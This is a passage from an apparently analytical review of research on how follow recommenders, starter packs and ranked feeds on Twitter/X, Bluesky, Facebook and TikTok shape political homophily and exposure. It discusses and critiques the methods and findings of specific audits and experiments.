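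The accounts that followed suggestions nevertheless ended up in tighter networks. Among the accounts they followed, 18 to 19% of possible ties existed, compared with 7 to 13% for the accounts that followed retweets. Ties were also more often mutual (72 to 77%, against 61%). One would expect this from a recommender that favours people with many shared contacts. The suggested accounts typically followed thousands of others, several times as many as the retweeted accounts did, and people who follow that many accounts may often be following back their own followers.

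Suggested accounts also typically had between 230,000 and 400,000 followers, while the retweeted accounts had between 20,000 and 30,000. The suggested accounts were about as popular as the accounts real users followed.

### What the audit counted as a cross-party tie

Duskin and colleagues interpret the higher E-I values as greater proportions of cross-party ties, but the last column of the table gives reason to doubt this. The researchers seem to have counted neutral accounts as external, along with accounts on the other side. If they did, the index would equal one minus twice the own-side share, and five of the six published values match this formula. The formula would also hold if the networks had no neutral accounts, but they did include some.

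The sixth value, 0.31 for the accounts that started with a Democrat and followed suggestions, corresponds to an own-side share of 34.5%, but the reported share is 40.5%. Twitter suspended one of the twenty accounts, and the figures for this group show four accounts instead of five. The mismatch could have arisen because one average included the suspended account and the other did not, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

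Counting neutral accounts as external can greatly change the index. Suppose a right-leaning account's follows are 20% right-leaning, 20% left-leaning and 60% neutral. Its index is 0.6 if neutral accounts count as external, which makes its network look as if it consists mostly of opponents, but 0 if only partisan accounts count. If 10% of the follows are left-leaning and 70% neutral, the first method still gives 0.6, but the second gives −0.33 because two thirds of the partisan follows are on the account's own side.

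The value of 0.61 for the accounts that started with a Republican therefore means that about four fifths of their follows were not right-leaning, though those follows were not necessarily left-leaning. Some of the apparent diversity may reflect less political networks, and in their conclusion Duskin and colleagues describe the recommended networks as less politically focused.

There is some evidence of real mixing across parties. Two of the five accounts that started with a Republican candidate and took every suggestion ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. The recommender did not favor like-minded accounts for those two, since a user with no partisan preference who was shown both parties equally would have followed about as many accounts from each. An E-I index calculated without neutral accounts would show how far this was true of the other three.

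### How far the audit carries

Real users do not accept every suggestion, and following contacts' contacts regardless of party can by itself make a network more mixed. A user with the three-to-one preference found in the follow-back experiments would choose mostly co-partisans even from evenly mixed suggestions, and the system would base its next suggestions on those choices. Researchers cannot observe this interaction with automated accounts that accept every suggestion.

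The accounts that followed retweets do not represent human choice either. They picked accounts at random from those their contacts had retweeted, so any selection by party came from the contacts. The research on American elites found that retweets of politicians and commentators are strongly partisan. People who attract many retweets also tend to take part in political debates, which makes them easier to label as partisan. An account that posts partisan opinions but rarely retweets anyone would count as neutral under the audit's rule.

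The comparison with real users also has a weakness. The 42.5% is the right-leaning share of follows among a Republican candidate's followers, who include journalists, opponents and curious locals as well as Republicans. The share might well have been higher among Republican voters alone.

Each group had only five accounts, or four in one case, and each account started from a single follow. Duskin and colleagues acknowledge that chance events at the start may explain some odd results, such as two Democrat-seeded accounts that ended up with few left-leaning follows. The 11-point gap for Democratic candidates could easily be chance, but the Republican gap is harder to attribute to chance. All the Republican-seeded accounts that followed retweets ended up with mostly right-leaning follows, and all could have seen a larger share of misleading claims than the median real follower, while all those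 that followed suggestions could have seen a smaller share.

The audit also covers only Twitter in autumn 2022, while Musk was taking over. The users and algorithms have changed since, and changes to Twitter's data access prevent anyone from repeating the audit in the same form. Duskin and colleagues conclude that the recommender alone was not the main cause of political echo chambers on the platform. Their results support this to the extent that accepting suggestions blindly did not produce one-party networks, but they don't show how much the recommender contributed to the networks of users who were selective about what they accepted.

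### Starter packs and the people who compile them

Since June 26, 2024, Bluesky users have been able to recommend accounts to each other by publishing a "starter pack", a list of up to 150 accounts and three feeds. Other users can follow everyone on the list with one click or choose individual accounts. Newcomers can also join Bluesky through a pack and start with its members in their feed.

Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, examined all 335,416 Bluesky starter packs created by the end of 2024. Bluesky does not record when someone uses a pack, so they looked for bursts of follows and matched each burst to the pack whose member list most resembled the accounts followed. By this method, packs accounted for up to 43% of all follows on the busiest days. Packs created 309 million ties, about a fifth of the follow network, and 94% of these ties still existed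 at the end of the year.

Only 4.4% of users created these ties by following a whole pack, at about 280 ties each. The top fifth of packs accounted for 97% of the ties. The most successful pack, which listed "pro-democracy accounts", accounted for 7 million, and the main themes of the next ten were politics, journalism and media.

Following a pack of accounts can change the composition of a user's network considerably with a single click. Suppose a user has picked 20 political accounts one by one, 15 of them co-partisans, and then follows a pack of 50, of whom 48 are co-partisans. The co-partisan share rises from 75% to 90%. The user may have chosen the pack for its politics, but its curator chose the members.

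Balduf and colleagues compared people who appeared in packs with users who were not in any pack but had similar follower counts, account ages and activity. In the first week after joining a pack, members received 39% more new followers than the comparison users. After four weeks, the difference was 85%. People who created packs received 117% more new followers, and nearly all of them had included themselves in their own packs.

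These percentages probably overstate what packs do. A well-known journalist who has just arrived from X may have as few followers and posts as an unknown newcomer, and so be matched with one. But the journalist is more likely to be put in a pack, and would gain followers faster even without one. Balduf and colleagues tested for such hidden differences and found that their conclusion that packs have an effect would hold even if one user in a matched pair were three times as likely as the other to enter a pack. This makes it more credible that packs help, but does not confirm the 85% figure.

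Accounts that appeared in many starter packs already had more followers than others before Bluesky introduced the feature, and the gap widened afterwards. Lists made by people can therefore favour accounts that are already popular, as Twitter's algorithm did. However, Bluesky grew so fast in late 2024 that some of the widening could have happened without the packs.

Balduf and colleagues also suggest that packs may reinforce echo chambers. When they removed all the ties that packs had created, the number of separate components in the network hardly changed. They infer that packs mostly tighten existing communities and seldom connect different ones.

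This inference is weak. A component is a set of accounts in which every account can reach every other along follow links. Two parties can form one component with a single link in each direction between them, and adding more links between them would then not change the number of components. To test whether packs increase political homophily, researchers would need to compare the politics of follows that came from packs with those of other follows.

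### Whom the curators choose

*Who Belongs Together?*, a later study, analyses 2,718 packs that at least five people had used to join Bluesky, and compares what their members posted or shared. For packs about politics and journalism, it compares members with people from other packs on the same topic. The member's posts were closer to those of the rest of the pack in about 88% of comparisons and closer to the curator's in 85%, where chance would give 50%.

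Curators also chose people somewhat like themselves in other ways. In the politics and journalism packs, members matched the curator's apparent age group and gender each about 5 points more often than expected for the topic, and the curator's race about 2 points more often. Software estimated these traits, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that people who resemble active curators have a small advantage in gaining followers, but the data don't show whether curators preferred such people or knew more of them.

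Pack members followed one another back more often than they followed back outsiders, so packs partly reproduce existing social circles. Packs also contain accounts that users would not otherwise have found. In the typical pack, people who already followed at least five members followed only about a fifth of all its members.

Kumar, Swaminathan Xavier Prince and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Finding Common Ground* that curators use information beyond existing follows. They studied 365,842 packs with about two million accounts and compared the words that pairs of users had in common in their English posts. Two users who shared a pack were about twice as similar as two users who were equally well connected but shared none. The similarity was partly independent of how close the users were in the follow network. A recommender that relies only on friends of friends would miss some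 of these pairs.

None of these measures separates party from topic. Two climate scientists may use the same words because of their work, and two reporters who cover Congress may do so while voting differently. Bluesky's users also lean so far left that a curator who ignored politics would still produce mostly left-leaning packs.

Other platforms have taken up the idea in different forms. *Our ideas about packs* (Joy, 2025) presented plans for user-made collections on Mastodon, where a newcomer's chronological timeline stays mostly empty until they find people to follow. In early 2026, X announced "Starterpacks" (heise online, *Introduction of Starter Packs*), but it compiled the lists itself. Its head of product said the company had looked for the top posters "in every niche & country", according to Social Media Today. X's choice of political accounts could therefore affect the follows of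 a great many new users at once, whereas on Bluesky thousands of curators with different politics can compete for a newcomer's attention.

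## How much of what people see is set by whom they follow

A user's feed shows only some of the posts from the accounts they follow, and the user reads fewer still. Researchers therefore distinguish between what a user's contacts post (potential exposure), what the feed shows (actual exposure), and what the user clicks, likes or shares (engagement). The network is the main filter if opposing views are already rare in the contacts' posts, while feed ranking is the main filter if those views appear in the posts but drop out of the feed.

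Most of the evidence comes from Facebook, where some researchers have had access to records of what appeared in users' feeds. A Facebook friendship needs both people's consent, unlike a follow on X or Bluesky. Facebook users can also join groups and follow Pages, which belong to organisations and public figures.

### What dropped out at each stage in 2014

Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) report the first measurements of all three stages in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*. They used more than 226,000 articles about politics, world affairs and the economy that Americans shared on Facebook between July 2014 and January 2015. They scored each article by the average declared politics of the people who shared it. If those people were mostly conservatives, the article counted as cross-cutting for a liberal, regardless of its content.

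*Political science. Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a summary of the full paper, reports data on 10.1 million users. Their friends' posts gave them 3.8 billion chances to see the articles studied. The articles appeared in their feeds 903 million times, about a quarter of those chances, and users clicked on them 59 million times, about 7% of the times they appeared.

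| Source of the articles | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | 45% | 40% |
| The user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| The user's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Articles the user clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Whom people knew was by far the largest filter on cross-cutting articles for liberals, but for conservatives it was only slightly larger than their own choice of what to read. Friends' posts accounted for 22 of the 25 points that liberals lost, but only 6 of the 11 points that conservatives lost. Feed ranking removed only about one point for either side. Conservatives' friends reduced the odds that an article was cross-cutting by 23%, and conservatives' own clicks reduced them by a further 17%.

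Ranking also rarely hid every cross-cutting article. Among people whose friends had shared at least one cross-cutting and one like-minded article, 96% saw a cross-cutting article in their feed and 54% clicked on one. For like-minded articles, the figures were 99% and 87%.

### Objections to the 2015 study

Only 9% of American Facebook users declared their politics on their profiles, and the study left out everyone else. People who announce a political affiliation probably care more about politics than other users, so their friends and clicks may be unusually partisan.

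The stages also do not fully separate the effects of users' choices from those of algorithms. Facebook ranked posts partly by each user's past behaviour, so a liberal who had often skipped conservative articles would see fewer of them later. The point lost to ranking therefore partly reflects earlier choices. Facebook also suggested friends, so its algorithms had some influence on the network stage. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Solomon Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledges that he ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations when he described individual choice as more important than algorithms.

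Some readers also distrusted a study of Facebook by people who worked there. Messing later argued that outside academics should work with the company's researchers and register their analyses in advance, to guard against conflicts of interest and selective reporting. Meta, Facebook's parent company, adopted a version of this approach for a set of studies of the 2020 election.

### Why a study of 208 million users found more division

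One of those studies, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on nearly all American Facebook users. It measured segregation, meaning how far liberals and conservatives saw different political news. Segregation was high in what users could have seen, higher in what they saw, and higher still in what they engaged with. The researchers also found a large body of news with an almost entirely conservative audience, which had no liberal equivalent and contained most of the misinformation.

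Much of the contrast with 2015 comes from Pages and groups. Bakshy and colleagues counted only what friends shared, while the later study also counted posts from Pages and in groups. Green, McCabe and colleagues explain in *Curation Bubbles* (2025) that this matters because people may keep a relative as a friend despite the relative's politics, but follow a Page because of its politics. The Center for Social Media and Politics, in its summary of the 2020 project, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), confirms that political news from Pages and groups was more segregated than news from individual users. Following a Page is also the closest thing on Facebook to following an account on X, since it needs no consent and people often do it for the content. So the later study is probably the better guide to follow networks.

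Segregation also differs from the cross-cutting share. If liberals and conservatives lived in different towns and everyone read only neutral reports about their own town, the two groups would read entirely different articles. Segregation would then be complete, although nobody would be reading anything slanted.

Measured segregation also depends on whether researchers score single articles or whole outlets. A newspaper might have one liberal and one conservative columnist. If liberals see only the first columnist's articles and conservatives see only the second's, the newspaper has a mixed audience even though each article's audience is one-sided. Green and colleagues found this pattern in articles shared by 1.6 million Twitter users and in Facebook data. Partisans pick congenial articles from many sources, including some that seem moderate on average.

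This difference led to a dispute about whether Facebook's ranking increased segregation. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that segregation increased from potential to actual exposure when González-Bailón and colleagues scored outlets. When they scored single articles, which he considers the better method, segregation was about the same before and after ranking.

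González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this average hides opposite effects. Ranking made articles from individual users and Pages more segregated, but made articles from groups much less segregated. They also reported that segregation increased among the most politically active users. When they measured how far audiences cluster at the two political extremes, they found that ranking increased this division for both articles and outlets.

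The two sides disagree less than it appears from their letters. Both accept that ranking increased segregation in posts from users and Pages, though Messing sees only traces of an increase, while González-Bailón and Lazer consider it large enough to matter. Neither side disputes that segregation was already high before ranking. For someone who uses Facebook mainly to follow friends and Pages, ranking probably added to a division that already existed in the network.

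Estimates from one period may not apply to another, because Facebook keeps changing its feed. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. The gap between the outlets liberals and conservatives engaged with widened in two shifts, which the researchers link to two major feed updates. The timing fits, but such data cannot rule out other causes. The researchers also scored outlets rather than individual articles.

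### How much friends' posts can explain

*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much friends contribute to what people see. The researchers trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score the slant of about a million articles that leading American outlets published in 2019. The model scored articles by their text, whereas the earlier Facebook studies had judged them by their audience. On Facebook, the average articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on were almost as far apart in slant as the average articles of Fox News and the *New York Times*. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average score, the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank by about a third.

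If users had clicked at random on the articles in their feeds, this gap in clicks would have been 17% smaller, so what they saw accounted for 83% of it. The researchers also estimated that if feeds had matched what friends shared, the gap in what people saw would have been at least 60% of its actual size. Together, these figures imply that friends' posts could account for at least half of the gap in clicks (0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50). Pages, groups and ranking could account for much of the rest.

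The 60% figure is a rough estimate, as the researchers acknowledge, and the feeds depended partly on earlier clicks. The overall gap is more certain. Braghieri and colleagues had to infer Facebook users' party registration from data on Twitter users, but a separate sample of web users with known registration gave almost the same result.

### An experiment that showed users less from their own side

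Two experiments in the 2020 election project changed volunteers' feeds to test what would happen if the platform ranked posts differently, which records of feeds cannot show. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the company could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what American Facebook users normally saw. A Facebook classifier estimated every user's politics, so the figures do not depend on users declaring their politics. The median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users received more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the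 median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 users. For about half of them, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources lower in the feed, including non-political posts such as holiday photos.

| Source of what users saw | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

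Politically neutral sources replaced more of the lost like-minded content than opposing sources did. Among sources with a clear leaning, the like-minded share fell from 72% to 56%, so the changed feed still favoured the user's own side. The researchers demoted like-minded content as much as they could without leaving some users with nearly empty feeds. Ranking could therefore change the mix considerably, but a feed drawn from existing contacts can only show what those contacts post.

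Users partly offset the change. They engaged less with like-minded content in total, because they saw less of it, but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. They also became slightly less likely to engage with each opposing post.

The change had no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The data rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. The researchers also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people whose feeds had been especially like-minded before the change, and none was statistically significant.

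### An experiment that switched off ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. The Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, so the ranked feed had been showing users a smaller share of these posts than their networks offered.

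The other effects of chronological feeds were mixed. Judging by figures in the Center for Social Media and Politics' summary, political content on Facebook rose from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%, and content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Uncivil content fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook or Instagram than people with ranked feeds. Neither political knowledge nor polarisation changed significantly.

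The experiment also found that ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources, which Messing cites against the idea of a filter bubble. González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the experiment compared two feeds for a limited group of volunteers and was not designed to compare potential with actual exposure across the platform.

### What the null results leave open

Both experiments changed feeds for three months during a heated election. The participants also got information elsewhere, and many had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects that had built up before the experiment, although results did not differ by how long people had been on Facebook. They also warn that showing people more like-minded content might do more harm than showing them less does good. For ethical reasons, they did not test this.

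Fraxanet and colleagues note that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed in 2020, which overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment. If these changes made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, the experiment would have understated ranking's usual effect.

A wider limitation of the experiment by Guess and colleagues is that each participant's friends kept their ordinary feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* argues that if ranking rewards divisive posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those too. Messing also cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argue that the experiments were too imprecise to detect small effects that might accumulate.

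These objections concern attitudes more than exposure, which both experiments changed substantially. The null effects on Facebook also may not hold on other platforms. *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues) found that X's ranked feed shifted some political opinions in 2023.

### Posts from accounts users do not follow

The Facebook studies of 2014 and 2020 could treat the feed as a selection from a user's own friends, Pages and groups. But on X, about half of the main "For You" feed in late 2024 came from accounts the user did not follow, up from 37% in 2023. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) reports both figures and examines posts from unfollowed accounts around the 2024 US election.

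The researchers created 120 accounts in four groups of 30. Each left-leaning or right-leaning account followed ten news outlets and four politicians or party bodies from its own side. Balanced accounts followed outlets and candidates from both sides, and neutral accounts followed nobody. None of the 120 accounts clicked, liked or replied. From 2 October to 19 November, the researchers collected 9.79 million posts from the accounts' feeds. In the feeds of accounts that followed anyone, 56 to 62% of posts came from accounts they did not follow.

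Even these posts from strangers depended on which fourteen users an account followed. Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning commentators and less of right-leaning ones than balanced accounts did, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. Among the most recommended users, those whom X amplified appeared on average 37% more in left-leaning accounts' feeds than in balanced ones, and 30% more in right-leaning accounts' feeds. These figures come from an index that gives more weight to posts near the top. The researchers had randomised the accounts' stated interests and birth dates, so the follow lists are the most likely cause of the differences.

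The audit does not show that recommended posts were more one-sided than posts from followed accounts. The partisan accounts followed only their own side, so any opposing post among the recommendations would have made their feeds more mixed. Comparing partisan accounts with balanced ones also cannot separate a strong preference for like-minded posts from ordinary personalisation.

Neutral accounts saw more posts from the right than from the left. Among the 20 users whose posts they saw most, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%. Balanced accounts saw a roughly even mix. A newcomer's feed can therefore lean to one side before they follow anyone, though the audit does not show whether the ranking formula or the supply of popular posts in an election season caused this.

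### A feed that learns from arguments

Real users also react to what they see, and their reactions can shift a feed in another direction. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts.

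404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. The researchers attribute this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to weight them heavily, so a user who argued with an infuriating post would then see more posts like it. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, either because X had more right-wing content or because Democrats were more willing to argue with posts they disliked.

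A feed that showed users only posts they agreed with would not produce this result. However, the study measured personal values rather than party, and a Democrat's feed might include a post by another Democrat that clashes with her values. The study was also observational, so it does not prove that replies caused the amplification. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had led people to see more such posts. He said that X had since given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold.

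The two studies of X may have reached different results because their accounts behaved differently. Ye and colleagues' accounts never replied to anything, so the algorithm had little information about them beyond whom they followed, and it showed them posts from like-minded strangers. Epstein and colleagues studied people who argued in replies. If their explanation is right, a user's replies can partly offset the effect of following like-minded accounts, but they do so by adding posts that make the user angry.

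What a feed recommends also depends on which other behaviour it learns from. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, gave people in Britain and the United States two minutes with an imitation social media feed that contained equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts. When two people's politics differed by one standard deviation, the more right-wing person had only about 8% higher odds of opening a right-wing rather than a left-wing post to read the rest, but nearly twice the odds of liking or sharing one. An algorithm trained on likes would therefore infer more partisan tastes than one trained on what people open. Partisan cues may be more obvious on real platforms, which could narrow the difference.

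### TikTok and feeds that hardly use follows

On TikTok, the "For You" feed consists almost entirely of algorithmic recommendations, and whom a user follows has little effect on it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 audits with automated accounts in three US states. They seeded each account with Democratic or Republican content, then collected more than 280,000 recommendations in total over 27 weeks.

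Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did. Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, and most of it attacked Democrats. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the videos' engagement, and were concentrated among Republican channels with large audiences. Feeds can thus become politically unbalanced even when accounts follow hardly anyone. A count of cross-party content that ignored its hostility would also make the Democratic-seeded feeds look more diverse.

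As feeds rely less on follows, homophily in the follow network becomes a weaker guide to what people see. If half of a feed comes from followed accounts and 80% of those posts are like-minded, between 40% and 90% of the whole feed could be like-minded, depending on what the platform puts in the other half. Follows still influence that other half, as the audit of X found, but so do users' reactions and the supply of popular posts. A chronological feed of followed accounts is no longer a complete baseline for such a platform, because it has nothing to compare with the recommended posts from accounts users don't follow.

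## How a ranked feed changes whom people follow

A ranked feed such as X's "For You" feed can change whom users follow by showing them posts from accounts they do not already follow. If a user follows one of these accounts, its posts also appear in their "Following" feed, which in 2023 showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, then finds ten more in the "For You" feed and follows those too. If she later switches to the "Following" feed, the algorithm no longer picks the posts she sees, but it has already influenced which accounts they come from. If the ten new accounts post three times as often as the others, they supply 23% of her chronological feed. They can also lead her to more accounts through reposts and account suggestions that draw on her contacts' contacts.

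### An experiment that switched the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how a ranked feed changes whom people follow, using American X users in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. The polling firm YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

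This design combines two experiments. Among people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched with those who stayed, which gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who began on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds, against 14.6% of the chronological ones, and liberal posts made up 33.0%, against 32.0%. The algorithmic feeds also had more posts from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%) and far fewer from news outlets (11.3%, against 26.7%).

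Users who switched the algorithm on came to hold somewhat more conservative views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions. Party identification and dislike of the other party did not change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller calls the experiment very careful and its effects small. She also points out that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often, though the difference was small (22.7% versus 20.9%).

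### What happened to the follow lists

After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had shared their account names, and classified the followed accounts with a language model. Only 556 of these participants had begun on the chronological feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Type of account followed | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
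|---|---|---|
| Conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Liberal | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Liberal activists | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| News outlets | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Only the two increases for conservative accounts and conservative activists are statistically significant.

In the raw data, conservative accounts probably made up an average of 11.7% of the accounts followed by users who switched the algorithm on, compared with 8.0% for those who stayed on the chronological feed. The article describes these figures as the percentages of users who followed any conservative account, but the confidence interval for the difference (0.5 to 7.0 points) is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure with 556 users, and one of the article's charts labels the same outcome as a share. For someone who follows 200 accounts, the difference would be about seven accounts.

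The change in follows also affected what users would see without the algorithm. The browser extension recorded the chronological feed even for people assigned to the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for users who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. Gauthier and colleagues report this as a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. Since the chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, the extra posts must have come mainly from new or different follows. The effect on posts could be larger than the effect on follows because conservative accounts posted more often than others.

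The 9-point estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

The researchers also have no follow lists from before the experiment. They cannot tell which accounts users added or dropped, or whether users found the new ones in the feed, in the account suggestions or elsewhere. Random assignment to a feed makes the groups comparable on average, but among 556 people some chance differences in earlier follows are likely. It is reassuring that the content of users' chronological feeds did not differ between the groups before the experiment.

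The algorithm raised liberal activists' share of posts by 3.1 points and conservative activists' share by 2.8 points, yet only conservative activists gained followers, while follows of liberal activists hardly changed. Visibility alone does not explain this difference. Perhaps many users already followed the liberal activists they liked, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by more than two to one. Republicans and independents may also have responded more strongly to what they saw, as they seem to have done in their political attitudes.

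### Why switching the algorithm off might change nothing

Once a user follows an account, it stays on their list until they remove it. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this helps explain their asymmetric results. People who had long used the algorithmic feed had already followed accounts they found there, and they kept seeing those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. This could also explain why the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

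Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, treat the X experiment as a clear example of hysteresis, meaning that removing a cause does not undo its effect. They compare it to testing a language-learning app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a temporary change to the feed does not undo follows that earlier recommendations encouraged.

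Persistent follows alone do not explain the null result, however. About half of the people who began on the algorithmic feed stayed on it. If the algorithm had kept leading them to follow conservative accounts as fast as it did new users, they would have ended up with a higher conservative share than those who left. Instead, the share was about 10% in both groups. The effect on follows must therefore have levelled off among long-time users or been smaller for them from the start.

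That second possibility is hard to exclude, because most people who used the chronological feed had made an effort to choose it. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a college degree (63% versus 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. The effects on attitudes remained asymmetric when Gauthier and colleagues weighted the two groups to match on these traits. But people who want control over their feed may also differ in ways the survey did not measure. For instance, they might think harder about whom to follow and so react more when a feed shows them new accounts.

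This selection makes it uncertain whether users of the default feed once went through the same change. It does not undermine the effect of switching the algorithm on, since the researchers assigned feeds at random among people who had started with the same one. The smaller sample adds some uncertainty too. In the published estimates for conservative accounts, the two effects are about 2.2 standard errors from being equal and opposite, so chance is an unlikely but still plausible explanation for the asymmetry.

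According to a Nature Asia press summary, the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed". The experiment did not test this directly, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. The closest evidence is the record of what new users of the algorithm would have seen in their chronological feeds. It shows that if they had switched back, their changed follow lists would at first have affected what they saw. A third phase, in which these users returned to the chronological feed for several months, would show whether they kept following the new accounts and whether their views moved back.

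Changed follow lists also complicate the use of a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates such a feed with a simple rule:

chance of seeing account j = posts by j / posts by all followed accounts

The study describes this as removing the recommender's structural bias. It removes the effect of current ranking, but if an earlier algorithm led the user to follow account j, that account is still in the list of followed accounts. Comparing the two feeds is therefore likely to understate the algorithm's effect over the years, even without counting the influence of contacts who still use the ranked feed.

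### A shift to the right is not a shift toward the like-minded

The X experiment found that users followed more conservative accounts, which increases homophily only if those users are conservative themselves. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each follow 20 political accounts, 18 of them co-partisan, and each adds three conservative accounts. The Republican's like-minded share rises from 90% to 91%, while the Democrat's falls from 90% to 78% and their E-I index goes from −0.80 to −0.57. If Democrats and Republicans respond equally, the algorithm moves the whole network to the right but makes it less homophilous.

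Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, so the algorithm gave Democrats a slightly more mixed selection. For Republicans and independents, whom the researchers combined, the conservative share was 52.4% in chronological feeds and 54.2% in algorithmic ones. The algorithm probably made Republicans' feeds a little more like-minded, but this can't be confirmed from the combined figure. In both groups, however, the algorithm favoured posts by activists from the user's own side.

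The main results for follows do not separate the parties. If Republicans and independents followed most of the additional conservative accounts, as the results for attitudes would suggest, homophily among Republicans probably increased. If Democrats followed many of them, overall homophily could have fallen. (Some Democrats may also have followed conservative activists in order to argue with them.)

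A later audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), also found a shift in one direction. It ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. The language model GPT-4o operated the accounts and simulated 14 fictional Americans, with 80 accounts for each. It chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions, browsed both feeds, and decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

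Right-leaning posts were 22% more common in the "For You" feed than in the "Following" feed for left-leaning users, and 25% more common for right-leaning users. Left-leaning posts were about equally common in both feeds for left-leaning users, but 17% less common in the "For You" feed for right-leaning users. The algorithm therefore made feeds more one-sided for right-leaning users and more mixed for left-leaning users. Although more mixed, the "For You" feed also showed the invented left-leaning users 80% more toxic posts than the "Following" feed did.

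Morosini and colleagues measured posts rather than changes in follows, and the language model may not have reacted to posts as real people would. The comparison between feeds is also imperfect because when an invented user followed someone from the "For You" feed, that account's posts could then appear in the "Following" feed. The researchers expect that this made the two feeds more alike. If so, the true differences are larger than the measured ones.

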